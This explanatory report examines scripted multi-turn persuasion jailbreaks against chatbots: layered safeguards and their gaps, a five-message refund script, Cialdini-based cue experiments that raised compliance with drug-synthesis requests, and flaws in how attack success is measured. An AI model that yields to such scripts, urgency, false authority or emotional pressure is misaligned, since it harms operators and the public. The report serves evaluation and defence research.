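# Robustness of chatbot safety to scripted multi-turn persuasion

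## What is a persuasion script, and what is it up against?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their developers train them to be helpful in conversation and to refuse some requests. A chatbot asked for help with a burglary will normally refuse, or answer only the harmless part of the question, such as what sentence a burglar can expect. Both responses are safety behaviour, meaning what a chatbot does to avoid causing harm. A technique for getting round safety behaviour is called a jailbreak.

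A persuasion script is a jailbreak that needs no programming. Someone writes a sequence of user messages before the conversation starts, then sends them in order, whatever the chatbot replies. The messages apply everyday kinds of pressure, such as claiming that there is a deadline, that the boss has already agreed, or that the user is in tears. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply, so a script of five messages runs for five turns.

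*Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) provides a particularly clear example. Kumarappan and Mujoo used GPT-5 to help fill two five-message patterns with different topics, producing 1,500 scripts that each start with innocuous messages and end with a request a chatbot ought to refuse. They sent the scripts unchanged to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A judge model, which is a language model that labels each reply as harmful compliance or not, graded the replies. From these grades they calculated an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the chatbot gives the harmful answer, under a stated rule for counting attempts and successes. They had chosen the two patterns beforehand by trying several framings and keeping those that worked best.

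### Attacks that resemble a script

A persuasion script is most similar to a single persuasive message. Such a message contains a persuasion cue, a part that the sender adds to raise compliance without changing the request. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested such cues, mostly in single messages, and found that they raised compliance with requests for drug synthesis from 35.3% to 51.3%. A single message has no build-up from earlier turns, so its success depends on its wording. When a script succeeds, either the cues or the build-up may be responsible, and the success rate alone cannot separate their effects.

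A pretext is a claimed role or purpose that makes a harmful request look legitimate. Unlike a deadline, a claim to be a criminologist changes what the request appears to be for. If the claim is true, it may be sensible for a chatbot to give a fuller answer than it would give a stranger. In practice, pretext and pressure overlap, since someone who claims to be a police officer is both offering a reason for the request and invoking authority.

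An adaptive attacker is a person or program that chooses each message based on the chatbot's last reply. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, describes automated versions, in which two or more AI systems reword a harmful request and judge the results until some wording works. The number of turns does not determine whether an attack is adaptive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models' safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a follow-up message as static if it is the same whatever the chatbot replies. It reserves "dynamic" for methods that query the target repeatedly and adjust to the responses. An attack written by a language model can also be static, if the model never sees the target's response.

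Timm and colleagues' examples of dynamic methods include GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a computer search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when someone adds it to a request. The string usually looks like gibberish, and finding one takes technical knowledge and, for GCG, access to the model's internals. Once someone has found a string, anyone can paste it, as with a script. But the string carries no meaning that a person could follow, whereas a persuasion script consists of sentences that an honest customer might type. The psychology of persuasion therefore can't explain why the string works, and a filter that looks for unnatural text has a fair chance of catching it.

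### The layers of chatbot safety

Developers of the leading chatbots combine several imperfect safeguards instead of relying on the model alone. This approach is known as defence in depth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such combinations are increasingly common, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

The innermost layer is the model's trained tendency to refuse. Because this is a tendency to produce one kind of text rather than another, the preceding text can shift it. It also varies a good deal between models. In cybersecurity jailbreak tests reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the improvement extends to longer interactions, which matters because scripts work over several turns. OpenAI has also trained Astra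 to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk, so it can respond more strictly to the same script on one account than on another.

Guard models are classifiers, separate from the chatbot, that check messages or replies and can block them. Anthropic runs them on every user request to its Claude Fable models. Most blocked requests may go to a less capable model instead, so the chatbot that answers the later messages of a script may not be the one that received the first. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A plea that sways the chatbot may not affect the guard model, whose only job is to classify. But a guard model that scores one message at a time may find nothing wrong with any of the first four messages of a script, and the fifth may look milder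 than it is. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues for detectors that read the whole dialogue for this reason.

The outermost layer acts on the account and works more slowly. Anthropic warns users whose prompts appear to break its rules, and it links warnings for business customers to the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account. OpenAI suspends accounts temporarily and may close them permanently after repeated misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers every kind of breach, including use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't show how many people tried to persuade Claude. This layer does little against a script that works on the first attempt, but it is a bigger obstacle to someone who runs the same script two hundred times from one account.

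None of the outer layers protects a model whose weights anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out the guard models and has no account that a provider could suspend, so the trained refusal is the only protection left.

### Why earlier turns can change a later answer

A chatbot's replies depend on its conversation history, the earlier turns that the model reads before writing its next reply. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, the standard interface to Claude is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests and the developer's program sends the entire conversation again each time. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the transcript briefly.) According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the input at each turn consists of all the previous history plus the new message, and the reply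 then becomes part of the next input. In very long conversations the software may summarise or drop the oldest turns, but a script of five short messages is far too short for this to happen.

The model always receives the fifth message of a script with the four earlier messages and the chatbot's four replies, including any apology or half-promise. It bases its answer on all of that text, so a difference anywhere in it can change the answer.

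Earlier turns in a conversation can make a chatbot more or less likely to comply with a request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, in effect tested a two-message script on nine models. The first message was a large request, designed to draw a refusal, and the second was a smaller version of the same request. The requests were fairly mild, with each small one seeking a single negative opinion about a class of real institutions. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when Jordan made the small request directly, and 65.8% of the time after it had refused the large one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same script cut compliance from 24.7% to 1.7%. Opening with a harmless factual question instead lowered compliance on all nine models.

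A developer can also forge the conversation history sent to the model by inserting replies the chatbot never gave. This requires more access than a persuasion script does, because the sender of a script controls only the user's side of the conversation.

### Cialdini's seven principles

Most research on persuading chatbots borrows its categories from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* sorted the techniques of salespeople and fundraisers into six principles. He later added a seventh, unity (Paychex, 2021). Meincke and colleagues, including Cialdini, turned all seven into messages for chatbots.

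| Principle | The human tendency | How it can appear in a message | Needs an earlier turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to experts and officials | An expert makes or supports the request | No |
| Commitment | People try to act consistently with what they have already done | The chatbot first grants a smaller, related request | Yes |
| Liking | People cooperate with those they like | Praise for the chatbot | No |
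| Reciprocity | People return favours | The user offers some help first | No |
| Scarcity | People want what is about to run out | A time limit | No |
| Social proof | People do what comparable others do | A claim that many others do the same | No |
| Unity | People favour members of their own group | An appeal to family or shared identity | No |

Commitment is the exception because the chatbot needs an earlier statement or action to be consistent with. Its best-known form is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which getting agreement to a small request makes a larger one more likely to succeed. The other six fit in a single message, but an attacker can also spread them over several. In *Call Me A Jerk*, an earlier study of GPT-4o mini, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) announced the time limit in one message and made the request in the next. One version of reciprocity, the door-in-the-face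 technique that Jordan tested, does need an earlier turn. It may work on people because the requester's retreat to a smaller request looks like a concession, which the other side feels obliged to return, but psychologists still disagree about this explanation.

Of the three kinds of pressure most common in scripts, urgency is the easiest to classify. It is scarcity of time. False authority belongs under authority, though the label covers two different moves. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families. It classifies appeals to a real or invented expert as persuasion, and claims that the chatbot is running in a special administrator mode as privilege escalation, because those claims target the chain of command rather than the merits of the request.

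Emotional pressure is not one of the seven principles of persuasion. Flattery falls under liking and "we are family" under unity, but pity, guilt and threats don't fit comfortably under any of the seven. Giarrusso and colleagues group emotional appeals with reciprocity and commitment, and put coercion in a separate category. Experiments on the seven principles therefore provide rather little evidence about how chatbots respond to a user who pleads or threatens.

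### A refund after 41 days

Suppose a shop's chatbot isn't allowed to give refunds more than 30 days after purchase. A customer wants his money back for a kettle he bought 41 days ago, though nothing is wrong with it. He has found a five-message script on a forum.

In the first message he politely asks for a refund. In the second he adds that he needs the money by six o'clock because his rent is due. In the third he claims that the store manager has already approved the refund by phone. In the fourth he reproaches the chatbot, saying that its refusals have left him close to tears and that he thought the shop looked after its loyal customers. In the fifth he thanks the chatbot for accepting that his case is exceptional and tells it to go ahead.

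The chatbot answers the first message by citing the 30-day rule, and the customer's next message, about the rent, still works as a reply. The chatbot then apologises and offers store credit for the full price, and from here the script no longer fits the conversation. A customer who was improvising would take the credit or ask for half of it in cash. This one ignores the offer and claims to have the manager's approval. When the chatbot asks for the manager's name so that it can check, the customer gives no name and complains about refusals, although the chatbot has refused only once and has made a decent offer. In the fifth message, the customer thanks the chatbot for a concession it never made.

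A script can also cause problems by continuing after it has succeeded. If the chatbot had granted the refund after the second message, the other three would still have followed, and the story about the manager might have led it to reconsider. Jordan had a milder version of this problem. The second request works as a retreat only if the model has refused the first, and sometimes the model had already given part of the answer. Jordan kept those conversations in the main results and separately checked the ones in which the model had really refused.

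The kettle example also illustrates three effects that are easy to confuse. If the customer doesn't mention the rent in the second message and the outcome changes, the change comes from a persuasion cue. If he sends the fifth message by itself in a new conversation, any difference comes from the conversation history. If he responds to the offer of store credit, he is an adaptive attacker.

The refund example is too easy in one respect, because the 30-day rule is only an instruction from the shop, probably a few lines of text that the model reads before the conversation begins. Models learn to refuse help with weapons or drugs through extensive training, and guard models often back up those refusals, so a script that wins a refund may not work against them.

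### Why a fixed script matters

A fixed script is clumsy, but it is worth studying because it takes little effort to reuse. Once someone has written it, each use takes a few minutes of pasting, or a fraction of that if a program sends the messages. The person using it needs no skill, not even in arguing, and can try it unchanged on every new model on the day of release. An attack is said to transfer when it works on a model other than the one it was written for. A script that transferred well would work on many chatbots with little extra effort.

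Anthropic has proposed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Two are how much human effort the technique takes and how easily someone can obtain it. A script that worked on the first attempt and was available on a public forum would rate as severe on both. The other two are how much harmful capability the attacker gains and over how many tasks. A script that only gets refunds would rate very low on these.

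Reuse also helps researchers compare models. If they send the same five messages to ten models, differences in the results cannot come from differences in the attackers' skill.

Defenders can reuse scripts too. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against its new models. Timm and colleagues expect widely shared prompts to become less effective when people copy them word for word, because providers patch those exact attacks, but they expect the underlying mechanism to keep working when reworded. So when an old script fails on a new model, the model may have become harder to persuade, or its developer may have patched only that script. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that newer models comply far less when they detect a persuasion tactic, and that they had to make their own cues subtler as a result.

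## What would a fair test of a persuasion script look like?

Suppose a five-message script gets a harmful answer in 20% of conversations. That figure is not evidence of persuasion until someone measures how the same chatbot behaves without the persuasion. Testers can remove it in several ways, each of which rules out a different explanation of the 20%.

### Taking the persuasion out

The most basic test compares the script with the bare request, sent alone in a new conversation. If both succeed 20% of the time, the script has added nothing. A single reply per request is unreliable evidence, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and may refuse a message once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of fairly small models, found that the verdict from one reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. That level of agreement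 is enough to distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 60%, but not to identify the few requests that the chatbot grants only because of the script.

A script also makes the conversation longer, and length alone can change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks for AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10%. Most scripts are a few hundred words long, so *LongSafety* (2025) is more relevant. In that study, GPT-4o's share of safe answers dropped sharply with the first 500 words of added context and then barely changed. However, the added context was about the harmful topic, so it wasn't neutral.

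The script should therefore be compared with messages of equal length that apply no pressure. The customer with the kettle, for example, could write about its colour and capacity instead of the rent, the manager and the tears. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) gave web-browsing agents a neutral text of matched length, and even that changed how long they worked and how many sites they visited. If the comparison had been with no text at all, those changes would have been attributed to persuasion. The neutral version should also ask for the refund as often as the script does. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), which had language models try to persuade one another, repeating the conclusion made a text much more persuasive even at the same total length.

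To find out whether the earlier turns matter, the tester sends the last message without them, as Kumarappan and Mujoo did. The last message has to state the request in full, because otherwise it often makes no sense alone. If the message is just "go ahead" and the chatbot asks what it should go ahead with, its reply doesn't show that it resisted anything.

Testers can also change one part of the conversation history and keep the rest. *DailySafe* (2026) edits one earlier user message while keeping the final request and the chatbot's earlier replies fixed. In one case, the user wants to use a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance and has earlier given the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. Across 60 cases, GPT-6 Sol went along with the user's plan 17.2% of the time when the earlier message made it risky and 85.0% when it didn't. A test of persuasion would instead edit a detail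 that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the rent being due at six.

The conversation history also includes the chatbot's replies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations about ordinary tasks such as maths and coding. They kept the user's messages but replaced each earlier reply with a bare acknowledgement, padded in one version to the original length. They also replayed some conversations unedited, because a second run can come out differently by chance. Using this method on a persuasion script would separate the effect of the user's pleading from the effect of the chatbot's earlier apologies and half-promises.

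If a script contains a pretext, the test needs one more comparison, because the claimed purpose is information that the chatbot may be right to use. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) has a suitable design with four conditions: the query alone, the query with its innocent purpose in one message, a longer conversation that supplies the purpose, and a longer conversation that doesn't. If stating the purpose once works as well as a whole conversation, the build-up is unnecessary.

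### How often would asking again have worked?

A script of five messages can give the user five chances to get a harmful reply. If a bare request succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a 5% chance and five tries, that is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. If the tester counts a harmful reply at any turn, a five-turn script that succeeds 20% of the time has shown no effect of persuasion, because pasting the bare request into five new conversations would be expected to succeed slightly more often.

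Some reported gains look smaller next to this baseline. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns against 35% in a single turn, and attributes the gain to the attack's adapting to the chatbot's replies. Five independent single-turn tries, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues sent 160 bare requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

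The formula wrongly treats all requests as equally likely to succeed. If the chatbot instead always answers one request in twenty and never answers the other nineteen, the average is still 5%, but asking five times also yields only 5%. Real sets of requests fall somewhere in between, so 22.6% is the most that five independent tries can achieve from an average of 5%, and a script at 20% might have a real effect. Testers can measure the rate directly by sending each bare request five times and counting how many requests succeed at least once. Each try should start a new conversation so that earlier refusals don't influence later answers. The test also needs enough conversations, because 20 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 13% and 29%.

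Scoring only the last reply changes the baseline. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) defends this rule by arguing that counting success at any of *N* turns makes a conversation comparable to *N* separate attempts. If only the fifth reply counts, the script has one chance to succeed, so it should be compared with a single bare request. If that request succeeds 5% of the time and the script succeeds 20% of the time, the script has quadrupled the success rate.

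Scoring only the last reply and counting every reply should give similar results for scripts like Kumarappan and Mujoo's, which hold back the harmful request until the end. The results may differ for the kettle script. If the chatbot grants the refund at the second message but backtracks after the message about the manager, a tester who scores the last reply records that the script failed, even though the customer already has the refund. Scoring the last reply is better for learning whether the build-up works, while counting every reply is better for learning what a user can extract.

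### Choices that move the success rate

A fair test starts with requests that a chatbot should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if answered. Chatbots are more likely to answer requests like these without a script, which leaves little room for a script to raise the success rate.

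An average can also obscure which technique succeeded. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. Attacks using forged receipts went from 1 success in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Claims of authority went from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666, and the success rates of other types of attack hardly changed. Reporting only the total would have made extra turns look useful in general.

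The definition of success can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when the reply also had to be specific and convincing according to a judge model. For one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

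Judge models make mistakes in both directions, and the mistakes matter most when the chatbot's true rate of harmful replies is near zero. The measured rate includes both the harmful replies that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a chatbot that complies half the time will have a measured rate of 47.5%, which is close to the true rate. If the chatbot complies 1% of the time, the measured rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are false. False alarms also accumulate over turns. If this judge's errors are independent and the tester counts any flagged reply as a success, a chatbot that refuses everything will appear to give in during 22.6% of five-turn conversations.

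Such error rates are plausible. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 of the judge's verdicts on replies from models that process audio. The judge had flagged 43 safe replies as unsafe and missed three unsafe ones. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate, as a well-behaved chatbot might when a user pleads with it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found four judge models only slightly better than chance on average. But people labelled only replies that another judge had flagged, which left out the easy refusals, so the same judges would do better on an ordinary mixture of replies. Human labels are the best standard available, though *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that people also disagree about some replies.

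Finally, a tester has to decide whether to count replies or conversations. If 20 of 100 five-turn conversations each contain one harmful reply, the success rate is 20% by conversation and 4% by reply. Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which the tester counted.

### Why rates from different papers can't be ranked

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and declined to compare the published success rates of multi-turn attacks, which came from studies with different harmful requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. Chouldechova and colleagues liken ranking such rates to ranking two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. In a published comparison they cite, one method scored 89% and GCG, the search for gibberish strings,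 scored 31%, but the first method had 392 replies to choose from for each request and GCG had one.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter. They first ran five automated multi-turn attacks on GPT-5 with each attack's original settings and judge, allowing up to 50 exchanges. Then they limited every attack to ten exchanges and counted a success only if three judges agreed.

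| Attack | Success rate with its own settings and judge | Success rate under common limits and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% |

Crescendo moves from last place to second, and Foot-In-The-Door falls from second to last. Most of that fall comes from the judging, since using three judges with the original settings already lowers Foot-In-The-Door from 71.1% to 12.0%. The right-hand column compares the attacks on equal terms, but its figures may still be inaccurate, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

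Ulurmak and Kurban say that for a success rate to be interpretable, a study should state what counts as harmful, what the attacker can see and change, how many attempts are allowed, and how the judge treats partial answers. They also ask for the exact model version and settings, and for a check on how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests. This check matters because a chatbot that refused everything would resist every persuasion script but be useless.

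### Why published scripts go stale

Developers can train a model on a public script and on the requests it contains. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a defence against multi-turn attacks, draws 300 harmful behaviours from two public test sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. It uses 180 for training and validation and keeps 120 for the final evaluation. This split is sound within one study, but a later test of the defended model on all of HarmBench will include many requests it was trained on.

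Ulurmak and Kurban describe how researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set in style and difficulty. Some models did about equally well on both sets, while others did noticeably worse on the new one, and the gap tended to be larger for models that showed more signs of having seen the public problems. A tester could do the same with a script by keeping its structure and writing new messages around new requests. If the chatbot refuses the old version but gives in to the new one, its developer has probably blocked the old wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

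Secret tests stay useful longer, but outsiders can't check them. One compromise is to keep a small public set unchanged, so that results remain comparable over the years, and to add new unpublished scripts for each round of testing.

### Compliance and harm

A success rate normally counts any reply in which the chatbot tried to give the user what they asked for, even if the reply is useless. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged willingness to comply, so they counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. Scoring replies on how specific and convincing they are is stricter, but it doesn't solve this, because a wrong answer can be both.

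A correct answer may also add nothing to what the user could have found with a search engine. To measure the added harm, a tester would need experts to check the answers and a comparison with people who had only the web. Such a study costs far more than running a judge model, and it isn't needed to test whether persuasion can move a chatbot from refusing to complying, because even a useless answer is evidence that it can.

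The gap between compliance and harm is smaller when a chatbot can take actions as well as reply. *APort Vault* counted payments that the agent executed, so no one had to judge how helpful its replies were. Similarly, in the kettle example, the shop loses the price of a kettle once its chatbot pays out, even if the script was clumsy.

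## Do persuasion cues change what a chatbot agrees to do?

A persuasion cue can change a chatbot's answer even when the request stays the same. The best evidence comes from two experiments by Meincke and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Each experiment compared pairs of messages making the same request, one with a cue and one with a neutral substitute. The cues raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% in 2025, and from 35.3% to 51.3% in 2026, when the team used newer models. The size of the effect is less clear than its existence, because it depends heavily on what the neutral messages contained and which requests the team chose.

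### Two experiments with paired messages

In the 2025 experiment, Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. They wrote a persuasive and a neutral version of each request for each of Cialdini's seven principles. In the persuasive version for authority, for example, the user told the chatbot that a famous AI developer had said the chatbot would help. In the neutral version, the user credited the same assurance to someone who knew nothing about AI. The team ran each version 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations.

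The reciprocity and scarcity messages needed a short conversation. For these, the team generated the chatbot's first reply once and reused it in every run so that only the cue differed. GPT-4o mini also judged the replies. For lidocaine, it checked whether the reply explained the synthesis, not whether the explanation was correct.

The 2026 experiment tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, so they generated intermediate text before answering. This time every request was for the synthesis of a regulated substance. The team took candidates from US government lists, grouped them by type, and ran a pilot on all of them. It then picked six, including a steroid, an opioid and a stimulant, from those that the models neither always refused nor always explained. The team ran every combination 500 times, producing 126,000 conversations.

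Newer models often give partial answers, so the judge model used three grades, which were no compliance, partial compliance (naming the ingredients but withholding details such as quantities) and full compliance. Dolan describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that they include partial answers. Human raters checked 70 conversations, and their grades correlated with the judge's at about 0.73, which is good but far from perfect agreement. With so many conversations in the study, grading errors are a bigger worry than chance.

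Each cell in the table gives the compliance rate for the neutral version, followed by the rate for the persuasive version.

| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100.0% | 0.7% → 100.0% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
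| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |
| All seven | 28.1% → 67.4% | 38.5% → 76.5% | 35.3% → 51.3% |

Commitment stands out in both years. In 2025, after the chatbot had given a milder insult or explained how to make a harmless compound, it granted the real request every time. Across the two requests combined, Meincke and colleagues report that compliance rose from 10% to 100%. The order of the other principles is much less stable. Scarcity was the second most effective principle for insults in 2025 and one of the weaker ones in 2026. The team warns against using its results to rank the principles, because each one's effect depends on the wording of the particular message.

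The 2026 effect appeared in models from more than one company. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. The most striking result came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which, according to the school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, explained how to make the steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when a sister asked. This is one of 126 combinations of model, substance and principle, and it is far from typical. Across all the models and substances, the unity cue raised compliance by 22 percentage points.

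### Does a cue work better than simply asking?

Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can choose between adding a cue and just asking, not only between a cue and its neutral version. The neutral version for commitment was the request with nothing added, so the table also shows how well just asking works.

In 2026 the bare request worked 47% of the time. Of the six persuasive versions other than commitment, scarcity and social proof did better than this, while authority, liking, reciprocity and unity did worse. The six averaged 46%, so a user who picked one at random would have gained nothing over asking plainly.

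A cue can raise compliance compared with the same message without it, yet do no better than the bare request, because the rest of the message also has an effect. The unity messages, for example, put the request inside a very short story in which someone approaches a chemistry student with a question. Compliance was 23% when that person was a stranger and 45% when she was the student's sister, which is about the same as for the bare request. The sister may be persuasive, or a stranger asking how to make a controlled drug may look suspicious, and making her a sister may only remove that suspicion. The pooled figures fit both explanations.

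The neutral messages of 2025 had even larger effects. For lidocaine, compliance with them ranged from 0.7% for the bare request to 99.9% for the neutral version of liking, which praised human beings instead of the chatbot and introduced the request as a chemistry question. Something in that message almost eliminated refusals without flattering the chatbot, so flattery could add almost nothing. For insults, compliance reached 90.4% with the neutral version of social proof, which gave a research purpose and the user's consent. These are closer to a pretext than to neutral filler.

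The 2025 baseline of 33.3% is therefore an average over seven different wordings. GPT-4o mini complied with about 10% of the bare requests. For the six principles other than commitment, its average compliance rate was 37% with the neutral messages and 67% with the persuasive ones. So roughly half of the gain over the bare requests came from the persuasion cues, and the other half from wording that the team had treated as neutral.

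The paired design is still the right way to isolate a cue, except in the case of commitment. The persuasive version of commitment included an earlier turn in which the chatbot complied with an easier request, while the neutral version had no earlier turn. The difference could come from a drive towards consistency, from the example set by the chatbot's own detailed answer, or from any earlier exchange on the same topic. In this report's terms, commitment tests conversation history, not a persuasion cue. Without it, the 2026 averages are 33.7% for the neutral messages and 46.0% for the persuasive ones, which reduces the average effect of a cue from 16 points to about 12.

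### The effect in odds

In the 2026 experiment, persuasive prompts raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The odds of compliance, which are the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying, rose from 0.546 (0.353/0.647) to 1.053 (0.513/0.487). That is an odds ratio of 1.93, slightly less than double, although Knowledge at Wharton reported that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds." The same calculation on the 2025 rates gives an odds ratio of 5.15.

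The magazine may still be right. Pooled rates usually give a smaller odds ratio than a model that accounts for differences between the requests. In the 2025 paper, Meincke and colleagues report an odds ratio of 5.25 from such a model. The 2026 experiment pooled three chatbots and six substances with very different baselines, so a similar adjustment could easily raise its odds ratio from 1.93 to above 2. But in everyday speech "odds" means "chances", and the chance of compliance rose by only 45%.

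Odds ratios also become useless when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. Commitment succeeded every time in 2025, so its estimated odds ratio was more than 100,000, which is an artefact according to the paper. Excluding commitment from the 2026 data reduces the pooled odds ratio to about 1.7.

### Are newer models harder to persuade?

The effect fell from 39 points to 16 between the two experiments, which Knowledge at Wharton presents as good news about newer models. The baselines were almost equal, so they can't explain the fall. But nearly everything else differed between the experiments, so the smaller effect may not mean that newer models are more resistant to persuasion.

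Meincke and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller effect in 2026. The 2025 model was smaller and had no reasoning step, and one of the 2025 requests, the insult, was easier. The easier request can't explain much of the difference, because the 2025 effect was almost the same for lidocaine (38 points) as for insults (39 points). Still, lidocaine is a fairly mild request too, and the team had not chosen it by the systematic method it used in 2026.

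The cues also changed between 2025 and 2026, which probably hides some of the newer models' resistance. In 2025 the time limit was a plain statement. In 2026, because obvious tactics now backfired, it was a countdown placed among routine technical details. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the tactic anyway, including one remark that the user was trying to butter the model up. For social proof, the 2025 messages cited the behaviour of other language models, but Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a survey of AIs has no effect and that a survey of people does. The 16 points are therefore the effect of cues that the team had reworked for newer models, and the 2025 cues might have had a smaller effect.

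The choice of substances also made a larger effect more likely. A cue cannot raise compliance that is already 100%, and it may not change a firm refusal. The team chose substances between these extremes, which left more room for the cues to change compliance than a random selection would have.

A pilot study in the 2025 paper suggests an explanation other than age. Meincke and colleagues repeated their experiment with four insults and three drugs on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini. The versions they used of the two models are less than three weeks apart. In 12 of the 49 combinations of request and principle, GPT-4o always complied with the neutral version, and in another 10 it always refused, with or without the cue. In the remaining 27, the cues raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Averaged over all 49, the effect was at most about 6 percentage points, compared with about 31 points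 for the same combinations on GPT-4o mini.

Two models of the same generation, given the same messages, differed by more than the 2025 and 2026 experiments did, so the fall from 39 points to 16 is weak evidence of a trend over time. The fall might reflect better safety training, the reasoning step, or which models the team picked.

The persuasion cues also had a larger effect on GPT-4o mini with the two original requests than with others. When the team tested three other insults and two other drugs in 70,000 more conversations, the effect fell to 28 points. The team had adjusted the messages for each principle to keep compliance from being near zero or near 100%, and those adjustments may have suited the original requests best.

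All the models in the two main experiments are smaller versions within their model families. Companies use such models widely because they cost less, so the results matter in practice. But GPT-4o's behaviour shows that a result from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

### Forty techniques and 400 attempts

The idea of testing persuasion psychology on chatbots is older than the Wharton experiments. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other fields, grouped into 15 strategies. The list covers Cialdini's main themes and several others he leaves out, such as logical appeals, storytelling, threats and false information.

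Researchers first trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests using a given persuasion technique. To test GPT-3.5, they took 42 requests from 14 categories of prohibited use and had the model write 20 versions of each request for every technique, which made 33,600 messages. GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests, but in every category some of the rewritten ones succeeded. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats did relatively badly. The best technique also depended on the topic. For example, logical appeals were much better at obtaining unauthorised legal advice than political campaign material, while appeals to negative emotions showed the opposite pattern.

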